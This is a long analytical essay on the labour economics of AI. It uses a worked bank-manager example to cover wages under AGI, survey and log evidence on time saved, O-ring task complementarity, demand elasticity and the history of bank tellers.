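In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) models what happens to pay when AI can do every kind of work given enough compute, and compute grows without limit. He divides work into two kinds. Growth eventually stalls without "bottleneck" work, such as producing energy, but can continue without more "supplementary" work, such as hospitality or crafts.

AI ends up doing all the bottleneck work, alone or alongside people. If people alone did some of it, the amount they could do would hold back everything else. After that, an extra hour of human work has the same effect as some extra compute. The long-run wage is therefore

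wage = value of a unit of compute × compute needed to replace the worker

where the second term refers to whichever of the worker's tasks takes the most compute to replicate. In the bank example this is the client review, which takes half an hour of AI capacity, and not the memo, which takes six minutes. Comparative advantage picks the task, and the price of compute sets the pay. For supplementary work that stays with people, the pay is lower still, because if it rose to the cost of replacing them, somebody would replace them.

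In this model, wages stop rising with the economy, and workers' share of income falls towards zero. But Restrepo proves that total wages end up no lower than they were before AGI. Workers could set up a zone without AI and produce what they produced before, so in an efficient economy their total wages must be at least the value of that output. In the bank example, an hour of reviewing was worth one memo before AI, because a person could write one in that time. With AI, an hour of reviewing pays $2, which buys five AI memos, so someone who wanted only memos and reviews would be better off.

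But workers need food and housing, and Restrepo acknowledges that his proof fails if the economy depends on other scarce resources, because the zone without AI would have to compete for them. He expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy, while Barnett expects their scarcity to eventually outweigh any added supply. The proof also applies only to total wages, so some workers can lose a great deal. If automation is limited by AI methods rather than compute, a worker's pay drops suddenly when AI learns the last task that only people with the worker's skills could do.

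Restrepo's most debatable assumption for client work is that enough compute can make up for a missing "human touch". He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if a superhuman team of experts were always available. Some clients might, if they want a person's attention, and then no amount of compute would replace the banker. Whether clients want this is an empirical question that we can't answer with the model.

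### Measuring the advantage again

Comparative advantage is a ratio that changes when AI improves more at some tasks than at others, which is the most useful point here for someone redesigning a job. In the table, an AI hour always costs $4 and the person always produces one memo or one review an hour.

| An AI hour yields | One AI review costs | The person should do | Most the person's hour is worth |
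|---|---|---|---|
| 10 memos or 2 reviews | 5 memos | Reviews | $2.00 |
| 100 memos or 20 reviews | 5 memos | Reviews | $0.20 |
| 10 memos or 20 reviews | half a memo | Memos | $0.40 |

If AI becomes ten times better at both tasks, the person keeps doing reviews but earns a tenth as much. If it becomes ten times better only at reviews, the person should switch to memos, even though neither the person's skills nor the AI's memo writing has changed.

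AI's abilities are uneven. Imas and colleagues cite tests in which legal AI tools beat practising lawyers on overall research accuracy, by 80 per cent to 71, but trailed them by 9 percentage points on tasks that needed judgment about context. In research engineering, AI models scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but half as high when both had 32 to 48 hours. These results are from 2024 and 2025, and AI has improved a lot since, so today's ratios will be different. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) describes METR's evidence that models can go from almost never succeeding at a task to almost always succeeding within a few years, although the MIT researchers dispute this.

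A fixed list of human traits is a poor guide to comparative advantage. Loaiza and Rigobon list qualities such as empathy, which people may well be good at, but empathy is not a task, so a bank can't compare its opportunity cost with that of writing memos. Such lists also leave out prices and dates. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that the areas where people keep an advantage will shrink as AI gets better at measuring things that only people could judge before. Workers also differ, and *Why I'm worried about job loss*, a February 2026 essay, points out that optimistic accounts tend to assume that most workers have the unwritten, strategic knowledge that complements AI.

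Studies that set out to measure comparative advantage can end up measuring something else. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* sensibly assesses each task at four stages of AI capability, because an advantage in writing can disappear from one stage to the next. But it instructs a language model to score tasks by whether a person would do the work more effectively, whether law or custom requires a person, or whether the work loses value when AI does it. The first criterion is absolute advantage. The instructions also suggest that a human advantage in building patient trust may persist at every stage, so it is less informative when the model finds one.

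A bank could work out what it would cost to replace an hour of the manager's time in each task. The manager has a comparative advantage in the tasks where that cost is highest. In the manager's week, AI saves 12 hours on documents and email but adds 3 hours of checking. At $60 an hour, that is $15 of checking for each hour saved, plus the cost of the software. Now suppose AI could also handle an hour of client contact, but the manager would then need 50 minutes to correct its mistakes. Replacing that hour would cost $50, so the manager's time is better spent with clients. If a new model cut the correction time to 10 minutes, the cost would fall to $10, and the manager would have the advantage in documents and email instead. The bank would have to redo this calculation with each new model, and it can't always consider each task separately. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) shows that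 leaving a step to AI can be cheaper when AI also does the steps around it.

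## How much time does AI free, and where does it go?

The bank's manager can spend more time with clients only if AI frees some hours and nothing else uses them up first. Most of the evidence on both points comes from surveys of workers. Some comes from software that logged what people did on their computers, and the two sometimes differ.

### Gross and net savings

The manager's 9 free hours are a net saving, the gross saving of 12 hours minus 3 hours of checking. The bank's net saving can be smaller. If AI makes the memos longer and a credit officer needs two more hours a week to read them, the bank saves only 7 hours. The average saving across all the bank's staff is lower still, because some do not use AI.

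Most surveys try to measure the worker's net time saving. For their quarterly American series, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, ask people who used generative AI for their job in the previous week how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. Careful respondents will subtract the time they spent prompting and checking, but they have to guess how long the work would have taken without AI, and their answers leave out any work that AI created for colleagues. Suh and Oh instead asked workers in Korea how AI had changed the weekly hours they spent on each of their main tasks. People can probably answer that more accurately, but their answers leave out any new tasks that came with the tool.

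### What workers report

| Survey | Date | Saving per user | Saving across all workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea | May–June 2025 | 3.8% (average) | 1.4% |
| United States | Late 2024 | 5.4% (average) | 1.4% |
| United States | Spring 2026 | About 5.5% (average) | 2.2% |
| Euro area | 2026 | 7.7% (median) | About 3.8% |

The first American figure per user comes from the St. Louis Fed's *Generative AI, Productivity and the Future of Work* (2025), an interview with Bick, and equals about 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week. The second is a rough calculation. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that in the second quarter of 2026, 39.2 per cent of American workers had recently used generative AI in their jobs, and 2.2 divided by 0.392 is about 5.5. Americans as a group therefore saved about 50 per cent more time in 2026 than in late 2024, but almost all of the increase came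 from more people using AI. The average user saved about the same as before, although the models had improved a great deal.

A European Central Bank (ECB) survey, described in Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study* (2026), found that the median AI user in the euro area saved three hours a week. The share of workers using AI doubled in two years to 52 per cent, and 48.8 per cent of workers both used it and saved time. The ECB's economists seem to have multiplied that 48.8 per cent by the median saving to estimate that AI saves 3.8 per cent of working time across all workers. This probably understates the total, because a small group reported very large savings, which pull the average above the median.

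More than nine in ten European users said they saved time, while about half of Korean users reported savings close to zero. A gap this wide probably comes more from how each survey asked the question than from differences between Korean and European offices.

The surveys agree more on which tasks AI saves the most time. In the ECB's survey, people who used AI to write or debug code saved almost eight hours a week, but only about 8 per cent of workers used it for that. Research, writing and editing were among the most common uses and saved much less. Suh and Oh found that AI reduced the time spent on 156 tasks by an average of 1.9 per cent. The largest reductions were 11.8 per cent for problem-solving and data analysis and 9.8 per cent for preparing educational materials. Ten tasks took longer with AI, mainly physical coordination and handling customer complaints.

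Bick and colleagues found that American workers in business and financial occupations, the closest group to the bank's manager, reported saving 1.5 per cent of all working hours in early 2025 and 3.2 per cent a year later. The later figure is about 1.3 hours in a 40-hour week, averaged over users and non-users. Saving nine hours a week would put the manager on a par with the few Korean users who saved more than 20 per cent, whom Suh and Oh call "super-savers". A third of Americans who used AI every day saved at least four hours a week, compared with about one in ten of those who used it on only one day.

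Averages also stay low because many people do not use AI in jobs where it would help. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) find in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* that people use AI in many occupations and for many tasks, but in most of them fewer than half of the workers use it.

### Where Danish and Korean workers put the time

The largest study of what workers do with the time AI frees comes from Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed workers in 11 occupations highly exposed to chatbots, including financial advisers, accountants, teachers and software developers. They invited 115,000 people late in 2024 and received about 25,000 complete responses from 7,000 workplaces. They then linked each response to Statistics Denmark's monthly records of pay, hours and occupation.

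Of the chatbot users, 85 per cent said they moved the time they saved to other tasks in their job, about 30 per cent said they spent more time on the same task, and fewer than 10 per cent said they took more breaks or leisure. People could give more than one answer. The figures are shares of people rather than hours, so someone who moved ten minutes a week counts the same as someone who moved a day. In an earlier version of the paper, the average saving was only 3 per cent of working time, as Futurism reported, and most people could easily absorb that much into other work. The answers support the premise that workers can redirect their time, but they do not show which tasks gained it or whether any of it went to clients or junior staff.

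Some of the time went to work that AI had created. Among users whose employers had done nothing to promote chatbots, 12 per cent said the tools had created extra work for them, and 8 per cent had taken on entirely new tasks. Where employers encouraged chatbots, supplied them or trained people to use them, about 18 per cent of users had taken on new tasks.

Humlum and Vestergaard categorised workers' descriptions of these new AI-related tasks. About 42 per cent involved producing content, such as prompting a chatbot for marketing copy. Quality review, ethics and compliance made up 35 per cent, and about 26 per cent involved fitting AI into the workplace, for example by writing rules on its use. Reviewing AI's work is therefore a large part of what AI adds to jobs, as in the manager's three hours of checking.

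AI also created new work for people who did not use it. About 4 per cent of non-users reported some, and the share was 10 per cent among teachers who had never used a chatbot, mostly because they had to monitor and respond to their students' use of chatbots. A survey that asks only users about time saved will miss this added work.

Humlum and Vestergaard then checked whether any of this affected pay or hours. They compared chatbot users with similar non-users from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 until December 2024. The average effect on earnings, wages and recorded hours was close to zero, and they could rule out effects larger than 2 per cent. This held even for daily users and for people whose employers had invested in chatbots. People chose whether to use chatbots, which could bias the comparison, but the results were the same when they relied only on differences between employers'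 policies.

If users saved 3 per cent of their time and took all of it as shorter hours, the records would probably have shown it. The time therefore mostly stayed within the working day. The records cannot show how people spent it, because they count an hour of chatting the same as an hour with a client.

The freed time did not lead to staff cuts either. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not hire fewer people or cut more jobs than others. Employment of young workers in Danish occupations exposed to AI has fallen, as it has in the United States, but the firms that adopted chatbots did not cause the fall. Some chatbot users moved to a different occupation, often IT support or clerical work. Their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers', but they were too few to affect the average.

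The Korean survey seems to contradict the Danish one. Suh and Oh asked workers how much they now produced in a task, counting their output before using AI as 100. The correlation between time saved and change in output was 0.008, effectively zero. From this, they concluded that most of the saved time became slack.

The question doesn't fully support that conclusion. If the bank's manager wrote the same number of memos in less time and spent the saved time with clients, the manager could look exactly like one who did nothing with it. Suh and Oh acknowledge that some savings went to other tasks. The Danish survey asked people directly, but some may not have wanted to admit to taking more breaks. The true share of slack is probably between the two results, but neither survey shows exactly where.

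### What the computers logged

Software logs don't depend on what workers remember or are willing to admit. The best evidence of this kind is a six-month field experiment at 66 firms, in which researchers randomly chose which of 7,137 office workers would get Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant built into the programs they already used for email, meetings and writing. Because access was random, keener or better organised workers could not skew the comparison.

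About 80 per cent of the workers offered Copilot used it in the second half of the trial. They spent two fewer hours a week on email and worked less outside normal hours. The researchers found no change in how much work people did or in the mix of their tasks.

According to an earlier analysis of the same trial, the average worker spent 11.7 hours a week on email before the trial began. Workers with Copilot replied to about as many conversations as before, so they were doing the same email work faster. They spent no less time in meetings and did not take the lead on more documents. Regular users gained almost four hours a week in email-free blocks of at least half an hour. But spending less time on email creates such blocks almost automatically, and the logs did not record whether people used them to think, phone clients or take a break.

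The researchers think people changed what they could change alone. Each person can manage their own inbox, but shortening a meeting needs everyone's agreement. Most participants also had few close colleagues with Copilot (about 12 per cent at the median). The trial therefore tested what happens when a firm hands out a tool without redesigning jobs. Its main lesson for the bank is that a new tool does not change the mix of tasks by itself.

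Another study did find a change in the mix of tasks, but in the opposite direction to the one the proposal expects. In *Generative AI and the Nature of Work*, Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues (2024) studied developers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. GitHub, the site where most of them work, gave its coding assistant, GitHub Copilot, free to people who maintained projects above a cut-off in a secret ranking. Developers just above and just below the cut-off should be very similar, so a sudden difference between them can be put down to the free access.

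The developers with free access spent 5.4 percentage points more of their recorded activity on coding and 10 points less on project management. Project management here includes sorting bug reports, assigning problems to people and reviewing others' code, and is the closest activity in the data to a manager's work with junior staff. These developers also worked in projects with about 17 fewer collaborators, compared with an average of 22. The effects shrank after the first year but were still visible after two years.

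In the task-based model, these developers treated coding and project management as substitutes. The assistant made coding easier, so they did more of it. They may also have wanted to code more, since surveys show that many maintainers prefer coding to administration. If the bank's manager behaved the same way, they would use AI that speeds up documents to produce more of them, and would spend less time with staff and clients.

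The size of the effect is hard to believe, though its direction is more plausible. Free access raised the share of developers who ever used the assistant by only about 6 percentage points. If those extra users accounted for the whole 10-point average fall in project management's share of activity, each would have had to cut that share by more than 100 points, which is impossible. Part of the effect must have come from somewhere else, perhaps from colleagues on the same projects who also had the assistant. The measure also counts actions rather than hours, and it covers only public projects. Hoffmann and colleagues estimate that about half of these developers' activity happens in private ones.

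MIT has disavowed a 2024 paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student there. The paper reported that materials scientists using AI shifted their time from generating ideas to judging the AI's suggestions.

The largest set of logs comes from ActivTrak, which sells software for monitoring employees' computers. Its 2026 report covers 163,638 employees at 1,111 companies between January 2023 and December 2025. For 10,584 users, ActivTrak compared the 180 days before they started using AI with the 180 days after, and found that no category of work took less time. According to Fortune (2026), time rose by 104 per cent on email, 145 per cent on chat and messaging and 94 per cent in business management tools.

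The Copilot trial, which is much more reliable, found the opposite for email. ActivTrak did not randomly assign people to use AI, and people may start using it just when they take on a new role or a busy project. The figures also seem inconsistent. If every category of work rose by at least 27 per cent, as Fortune reported, a 40-hour week would become more than 50 hours, yet the same report says that the workday is shrinking. More probably, people who started using AI did more of their work in programs that the software could track.

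IT Brief New Zealand reported that daily focus time fell by 9 per cent among AI users and hardly changed among other employees. This does not prove that AI broke up the users' days, but it is a reason to doubt that freed time always comes in blocks long enough for a client visit.

### Longer and denser days

People can also lose the time AI frees by taking on more work. Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan, of the University of California, Berkeley, spent eight months studying a 200-person technology company where employees had broad access to generative AI. Ye told the university's business school that she observed work on site, attended meetings and conducted more than 40 interviews.

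Employees began doing tasks that had belonged to colleagues, or that nobody would have attempted before. They sent prompts at lunch, before meetings and in the evening, filling what had been breaks with work. They kept several pieces of work going at once, and some ran multiple AI agents in the background while they reviewed code or sat in meetings. Often nobody had asked them to. They described a sense of momentum while working, but looking back, some said they felt busier and less able to switch off.

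Ye and Ranganathan did not measure hours or output, and they studied technology workers at one company, who may be unusual. But their account, unlike the surveys, can explain how people save time with AI and still work longer. A worker who saves an hour on each of five tasks and then takes on a sixth could honestly report saving five hours and still go home later. Ye suggests that firms protect time for uninterrupted work and for conversation with colleagues, because employees may not do so themselves.

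Time diaries from across the United States suggest the same. In *AI and the Extended Workday*, Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025) used the American Time Use Survey, in which people record what they did in the previous 24 hours in 15-minute intervals. Their main sample covers 124,385 people outside the technology sector from 2004 to 2023. They measured each occupation's exposure to AI by comparing descriptions of its tasks with AI patents. After ChatGPT's release, weekly working hours in an occupation at the 75th percentile of exposure rose by 3.75 hours relative to one at the 25th percentile. People in more exposed occupations also had less leisure, especially away from screens.

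Diaries are better than recollections of a typical week, but this estimate is too large to be the effect of AI alone. The diaries end in 2023, about a year after ChatGPT came out. Even if half the workers in the more exposed occupation already used AI, and only they worked longer, each would have had to add seven and a half hours a week to produce this estimate. The comparison also relies on exposure to AI, not actual use, so the estimate could include the effects of anything else that changed for office workers in 2023.

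Some evidence supports Jiang and colleagues' interpretation. The increase was larger in places where people searched more for AI on Google, and it did not seem to come from staff cuts that left the remaining workers with more to do. Jiang and colleagues attribute it partly to AI making an hour of work more productive, and partly to AI making it easier for employers to monitor effort. The Danish records suggest a much smaller effect on hours, less than 2 per cent in either direction, although they may miss unpaid evening work.

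At home, people seem to spend the time AI frees on leisure. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* examines internet browsing on home devices in the United States from 2021 to 2024. Households that adopted ChatGPT spent considerably more time on leisure browsing, while their time on productive online tasks did not change.

### What has moved by 2026

Nearly all of these results are about chatbots and assistants that complete a line of code or summarise a meeting. AI agents can now work on a task for hours without help and could free much more time, but the 2026 surveys do not yet show a jump. The time American workers saved rose from 2.0 per cent of all working hours in the last quarter of 2025 to 2.2 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, and stayed there in the second. In business and financial occupations it fell from 3.3 to 3.2 per cent over the winter.

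The survey by Bick and colleagues may not detect a jump in time saved. Its highest answer is more than four additional hours, so a worker whose agent did two days of work would choose the same answer as one who saved five hours. The question also asks about doing the same amount of work, but agents may mostly do work that nobody would have done otherwise, and respondents could count that work in very different ways.

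More use may not bring proportionally more benefit. In ActivTrak's data, employees who spent 7 to 10 per cent of their working hours in AI tools scored highest on its measure of productivity, but only 3 per cent of users were in that range. In an August article in Fortune (2026), ActivTrak's chief executive warned that managers who push staff towards the deepest level of use may see productivity gains stall while costs keep rising. ActivTrak's customers are employers who want to measure AI use and productivity, and its score may not reflect work that an agent does while the person's computer is idle.

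Agents could also free time in longer stretches. An agent that prepares a credit memo over an afternoon could leave the manager two or three free hours in a row, enough for a client visit. But some of the employees Ye watched ran several agents at once, and a manager who did the same would have more work to monitor during those hours.

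## When does it pay to redirect freed time rather than cut jobs?

Nine free hours a week for each of the bank's 40 managers add up to 360 hours, which cost the bank $21,600 at $60 an hour. The bank can redirect those hours or employ nine fewer managers. Redirecting them pays if an hour in its new use earns the bank more than $60, either by making each loan better or by letting the bank make more loans. Whether it does depends on how the tasks in a loan fit together and on how many more loans customers want.

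### When the quality of tasks multiplies

In the task-based model, doing one task well doesn't improve the quality of the others. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed an alternative, named after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. His model multiplies the qualities of all the tasks together, so one badly done task lowers the value of the rest.

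In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply this idea to a worker who divides a fixed number of hours among the tasks that machines have not taken over. Each time a machine takes over a task, the worker has more time for the remaining ones and does them better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism.

Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, sets out the algebra. A job has n tasks and the worker has h hours. Each hour on a task adds a to its quality, so a worker who divides the time evenly reaches a quality of ah/n on every task, and

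output before automation = (ah/n)^n

The employer can rent a machine that does a task at a fixed quality θ. If machines take k of the tasks, the worker has all h hours for the other n − k, and

output after automation = θ^k × (ah/(n − k))^(n − k)

Suppose a loan takes four tasks: the credit memo, the risk check, the client meeting and the negotiation of terms. The manager has four hours, the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it, and output is the product of the four qualities. With an hour on each task, output is 1. If the bank rents a machine that writes the memo at a quality of 0.5, the manager can spend an hour and 20 minutes on each of the other three tasks. Output then rises to 0.5 × (4/3)³, or about 1.19, even though the memo is half as good as before.

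Suppose instead that extra time can lift each remaining task only to 1.1, because a client has little more to say after the first hour. Output is then 0.5 × 1.1³, or about 0.67, and the bank would have done better to leave the memo with the manager. The bank would gain only if the machine's quality exceeded 0.75, compared with 0.42 in the first case.

Gans and Goldfarb's result therefore depends on how far extra time improves the remaining tasks. In the version Imas sets out, quality rises in proportion to time without limit, and an hour is equally productive in every task. Few real tasks are like that. *Automation Enables Specialization* reports some evidence for the mechanism from a field experiment with supermarket cashiers. Automating part of their job led them to put more effort into the rest, though a cashier's work is much easier to measure than a banker's.

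### Better loans or fewer managers

Suppose the machine writes the memo exactly as well as the manager did. The bank can now make the same loan with three hours of a manager's time instead of four and employ a quarter fewer managers, or it can keep the fourth hour and spread it over the other three tasks. If a standard loan earns the bank $300 before the manager's pay, the fourth hour is worth the following.

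| Quality each remaining task reaches | Value of the loan | What the fourth hour adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | $300 | $0 |
| 1.05 | $347 | $47 |
| 1.10 | $399 | $99 |
| 1.33 | $711 | $411 |

The hour costs $60, so the bank should redirect it in the last two cases and cut it in the first two. The bank breaks even if each of the three tasks improves by about 6.3 per cent. That threshold is low because the improvements multiply. If only the client meeting benefited from more time, it would have to improve by 20 per cent.

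These prices are invented, but a bank could estimate its own by giving some managers longer meetings and others a normal schedule, then comparing their loans a year later. Without such a test, the claim that more client time is valuable is a guess about when extra time stops helping.

### Why automation comes in lumps

Gans and Goldfarb find that when the qualities of a job's tasks multiply together to determine output, automating one task changes the gain from automating the others. An employer therefore can't always consider each task separately and automate it once a machine becomes cheap enough. It may need to automate several tasks together or none, even if the machines improve gradually.

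The four-task loan illustrates this. Suppose each machine rents for 1.4 units of output, more than the whole loan was worth at the start. The table shows output minus rent for machines at two slightly different quality levels.

| Tasks automated | Machine quality 0.97 | Machine quality 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Two | 0.96 | 1.04 |
| Three | −0.55 | −0.44 |

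At a quality of 0.97, the bank does best to automate nothing. At 0.98, it does best to automate two tasks at once, although automating either one alone would lose money. The first machine raises output by about 1.3, which is less than its rent. But it also gives the manager more time for the remaining tasks, which makes the loan more valuable, so the second machine adds about 1.5.

A bank that tests one tool for one task and sees no benefit could therefore be wrong to conclude that automation won't help, even if it has judged the tool correctly. *Workflows and Automation* offers a different reason for the same pattern. Doing one task can make a worker better at related ones, so when AI can do only a few of them, people keep doing some by hand to stay in practice. Output rises more once the employer can automate the rest.

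### Pay, and the last task a person does

Gans and Goldfarb find that labour income can rise when machines take over part of a job, because good machines make the remaining human tasks worth more. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in *Import AI 440* that they expect a rising "barrier" to automating the last tasks, since a worker with few tasks left can do each of them very well. One of their examples is a purchasing manager who no longer handles scheduling and paperwork and becomes a "super-negotiator".

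In the four-task loan, suppose machines of quality 1 have taken three tasks. The manager spends all four hours on the last task and reaches a quality of 4, so the barrier is the quality of 4 that a machine would need to match the manager.

Imas describes an opposing incentive. If a job has 20 tasks, the employer keeps paying a worker until all of them are automated. An employer considering a $10 million investment in automation therefore has much more reason to make it for the last task than for an earlier one.

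Both points can go into one calculation. If the wage is w and each machine rents for r, the bank replaces the manager once a machine's quality on the last task exceeds

4 − w + r

With a rent of 0.2 and a wage of 0.5, the machine needs a quality of 3.7 to replace the manager, which is close to the full barrier. If the manager's pay has risen to 3 because the work has become more valuable, a quality of 1.2 is enough. The more of the gain the worker receives, the lower the barrier becomes. A reader of Imas's essay concluded that people in such jobs should expect their value to rise and then drop quite suddenly. Gans makes the milder point that the effect on wages is harder to predict once full automation becomes credible, because the firm then has a better alternative to the worker.

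Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure scores overstate job losses where tasks are complements, because the scores add up tasks as if they were separate. That seems right for jobs with many linked tasks, such as management consulting, and it agrees with Hampole and colleagues' finding that concentrated exposure offsets some of the loss. Imas adds that the scores can understate the danger for jobs with few tasks. A long-haul lorry driver has low exposure to language models, but most of the job is driving, and if autonomous lorries become reliable, there may be few other tasks to redirect the driver's time to.

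### How many more loans will customers buy?

Even if extra time doesn't improve quality, the bank might keep all its managers by lending more. This depends on the price elasticity of demand (ε), the percentage increase in the quantity customers buy when the price falls by 1 per cent.

Let a be the labour needed for one loan after automation, as a fraction of the labour needed before. If the price follows labour cost, the price also falls to a times its old level. Customers then buy a^(−ε) times as many loans, and each loan takes a times as much labour, so employment changes by the factor

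a × a^(−ε) = a^(1−ε)

At the bank, 31 managers can do what 40 did, so a is 31/40, or 0.775.

| Price elasticity (ε) | Loans sold | Managers needed | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No change | 31 | −22.5% |
| 0.5 | +14% | 35 | −12% |
| 1 | +29% | 40 | None |
| 1.5 | +47% | 45 | +14% |

The bank needs fewer managers if demand is inelastic (ε below 1), however well it redesigns their jobs, and more managers if ε is above 1. This is the same argument as Jevons' paradox, the observation that more efficient steam engines raised total coal consumption.

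Assuming that price falls in proportion to labour cost overstates how many managers the bank would still need, because most of the price of a loan covers the bank's own borrowing and loans that fail. If the managers' time is 10 per cent of the cost, a saving of 22.5 per cent on that time lowers the price by only 2.25 per cent. At an elasticity of 1.5, employment then falls by 20 per cent instead of rising by 14 per cent. The elasticity would have to be about 11 to save every job. The bank might also keep the saving as profit instead of lowering its price.

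By this calculation, lower prices are unlikely to create enough demand to save jobs whose pay is a small part of the price customers pay. They are much more likely to do so where labour is most of the cost, as in legal advice or tutoring. For the relationship manager, it is more promising to attract clients by giving them more attention at the same price. Nine more hours with clients would need to bring in at least $540 of extra profit a week to cover the cost of those hours.

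### The bank tellers

Bank tellers are a well-known case of workers who kept their jobs after a machine took over their main task. David Autor reported in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015) that the number of cash machines in the United States grew from about 100,000 in 1995 to 400,000 in 2010. Yet the number of tellers rose from about 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010. Tellers handled less cash and spent more time selling services and getting to know customers.

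According to James Bessen's *Toil and Technology* (2015), the average urban bank branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004. Branches became cheaper to run, and banks increased the number of urban branches by 43 per cent. Together, these changes left about 93 per cent as many urban tellers as before (0.65 × 1.43), so the new branches made up for most of the tellers that each branch had lost.

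Clark reports that Gans and Goldfarb cite the tellers' move to "relationship banking" as a case where a model of separate tasks would have predicted sharp job losses. The case is weaker than it looks, because a model with separate tasks and enough demand would also predict that employment held up, and each branch did cut more than a third of its tellers. Autor also notes that deregulation, as well as lower teller costs, encouraged banks to open new branches.

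Teller employment fell after 2010. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 350,000 tellers in 2023, more than a third fewer than at the peak. Customers had moved to banking online and by phone, and banks had closed branches. Cash machines had taken over one of the teller's tasks but left customers a reason to visit, and banking by phone removed much of that reason. A teller's skill with customers was worth little if few of them came in. Redirecting tellers to relationships paid for a couple of decades, but anyone planning around that example today should also account for the later decline.

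### The last ten per cent

Amodei said in May 2026 that when AI automates 90 per cent of a job, everyone does the remaining 10 per cent. His claim is about both quality and demand. Gans reads it as an example of the focus mechanism, in which the remaining tenth of the job contains the bottlenecks that determine how good the service is.

Suppose a job has ten one-hour tasks and output depends on the quality of each task multiplied together. Machines take over nine tasks, and the worker spends all ten hours on the last one, making it ten times as good. If the machines work at 90 per cent of the worker's old quality, output is 0.9⁹ × 10, or about 3.9 times what it was. At 70 per cent, it falls to 0.7⁹ × 10, or about 0.4 times, because the combined losses on the nine automated tasks outweigh the gain on the tenth. The break-even quality is about 77 per cent.

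If spending ten hours on the last task instead of one makes it only twice as good, output at 90 per cent quality falls to about 0.8. The worker would have no reason to spend all day on that task, and could instead do the last tenth of several jobs. For everyone to stay busy this way, customers would have to buy about ten times as much.

Employment then depends heavily on demand. By the employment formula, if a is 0.1, 40 managers would become about 13 with an elasticity of 0.5, about 32 with 0.9, and about 126 with 1.5. A small error in estimating the elasticity changes the result little when AI saves a fifth of the labour but a lot when it saves nine-tenths. The elasticity is also unlikely to stay constant over such a large change, because people who already have all the loans or wills they need will not buy more at any price. So even if Amodei is right about the lawyers who remain, he could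 easily be wrong about how many there will be.

### Code that nobody ships

Software is the best place to look for these effects, because AI has gone further there than in any other office work and developers record every stage of their work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub from 2022 to 2026. It compared developers who adopted an AI tool with similarly active developers in the same week a year earlier, to avoid comparing them with people whose AI use elsewhere went undetected.

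They measured output at each stage of production. Developers write lines of code, bundle changes into commits, propose groups of commits to colleagues for review, and release a finished version. The figures below are the combined effect of three generations of AI: tools that complete a line as the developer types, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

| Stage | Change after adopting all three kinds of tool |
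|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Commits | +180% |
| Proposals for review | +150% |
| Projects worked on | +50% |
| Releases | +30% |

The table exaggerates the contrast a little. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not estimate an effect on releases for the agents that work alone, because those agents cannot release software. Excluding those agents, commits rise by 140 per cent, still far more than 30 per cent.

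Demirer and colleagues also counted new apps in four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. Three of the four had more new apps from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet, and either explanation fits the data. The data also exclude software that companies write for their own use, where AI may have helped more.

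Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output at one stage and human effort at the next. In a model where qualities simply multiply, as in Kremer's, the figure would be 1, so software production seems to depend on its weakest stage even more than the O-ring model implies. In their model, if the earlier stage's output rises by a factor A and human effort at the next stage stays the same, output at the next stage rises by the factor

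[θA^(−3) + 1 − θ]^(−1/3)

Here θ is the percentage by which the next stage's output rises when the earlier stage produces 1 per cent more, rather than a machine's quality as before.

If the same formula applied to the bank, with credit memos as the earlier stage, approvals as the next one and θ at 0.5, doubling the number of memos would raise approvals by 21 per cent. An unlimited supply of memos would raise them by only 26 per cent, because people would still have to review the memos. If the bank also moved enough freed time into reviewing to raise review effort by half, doubling the memos would raise approvals by 68 per cent.

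This is the strongest argument for redirecting freed time instead of cutting jobs. In this example, nearly all the benefit of cheaper memos depends on what people do at the next stage. Demirer and colleagues warn against applying their figures to other fields, so the software elasticity may not hold for lending, but the effect is likely to go in the same direction wherever a person has to approve the work.

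People don't necessarily move their freed time to the next stage by themselves. In the study by Hoffmann and colleagues, open-source developers shifted their activity towards coding and away from reviewing and organising. Eastwood reports that Demirer advises managers to make teams smaller and move people and money to the late stages, by retraining some developers or hiring others.

### Hypotheses waiting for a laboratory

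Scientists report the same kind of backlog. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. Those who saved time with AI saved nearly seven hours a week on average and put most of it back into research. The average leaves out everyone who reported no net saving, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026).

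Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44 per cent of the scientists surveyed said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection. About 41 per cent said they had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Among the scientists who saved time with AI, 46 per cent spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output.

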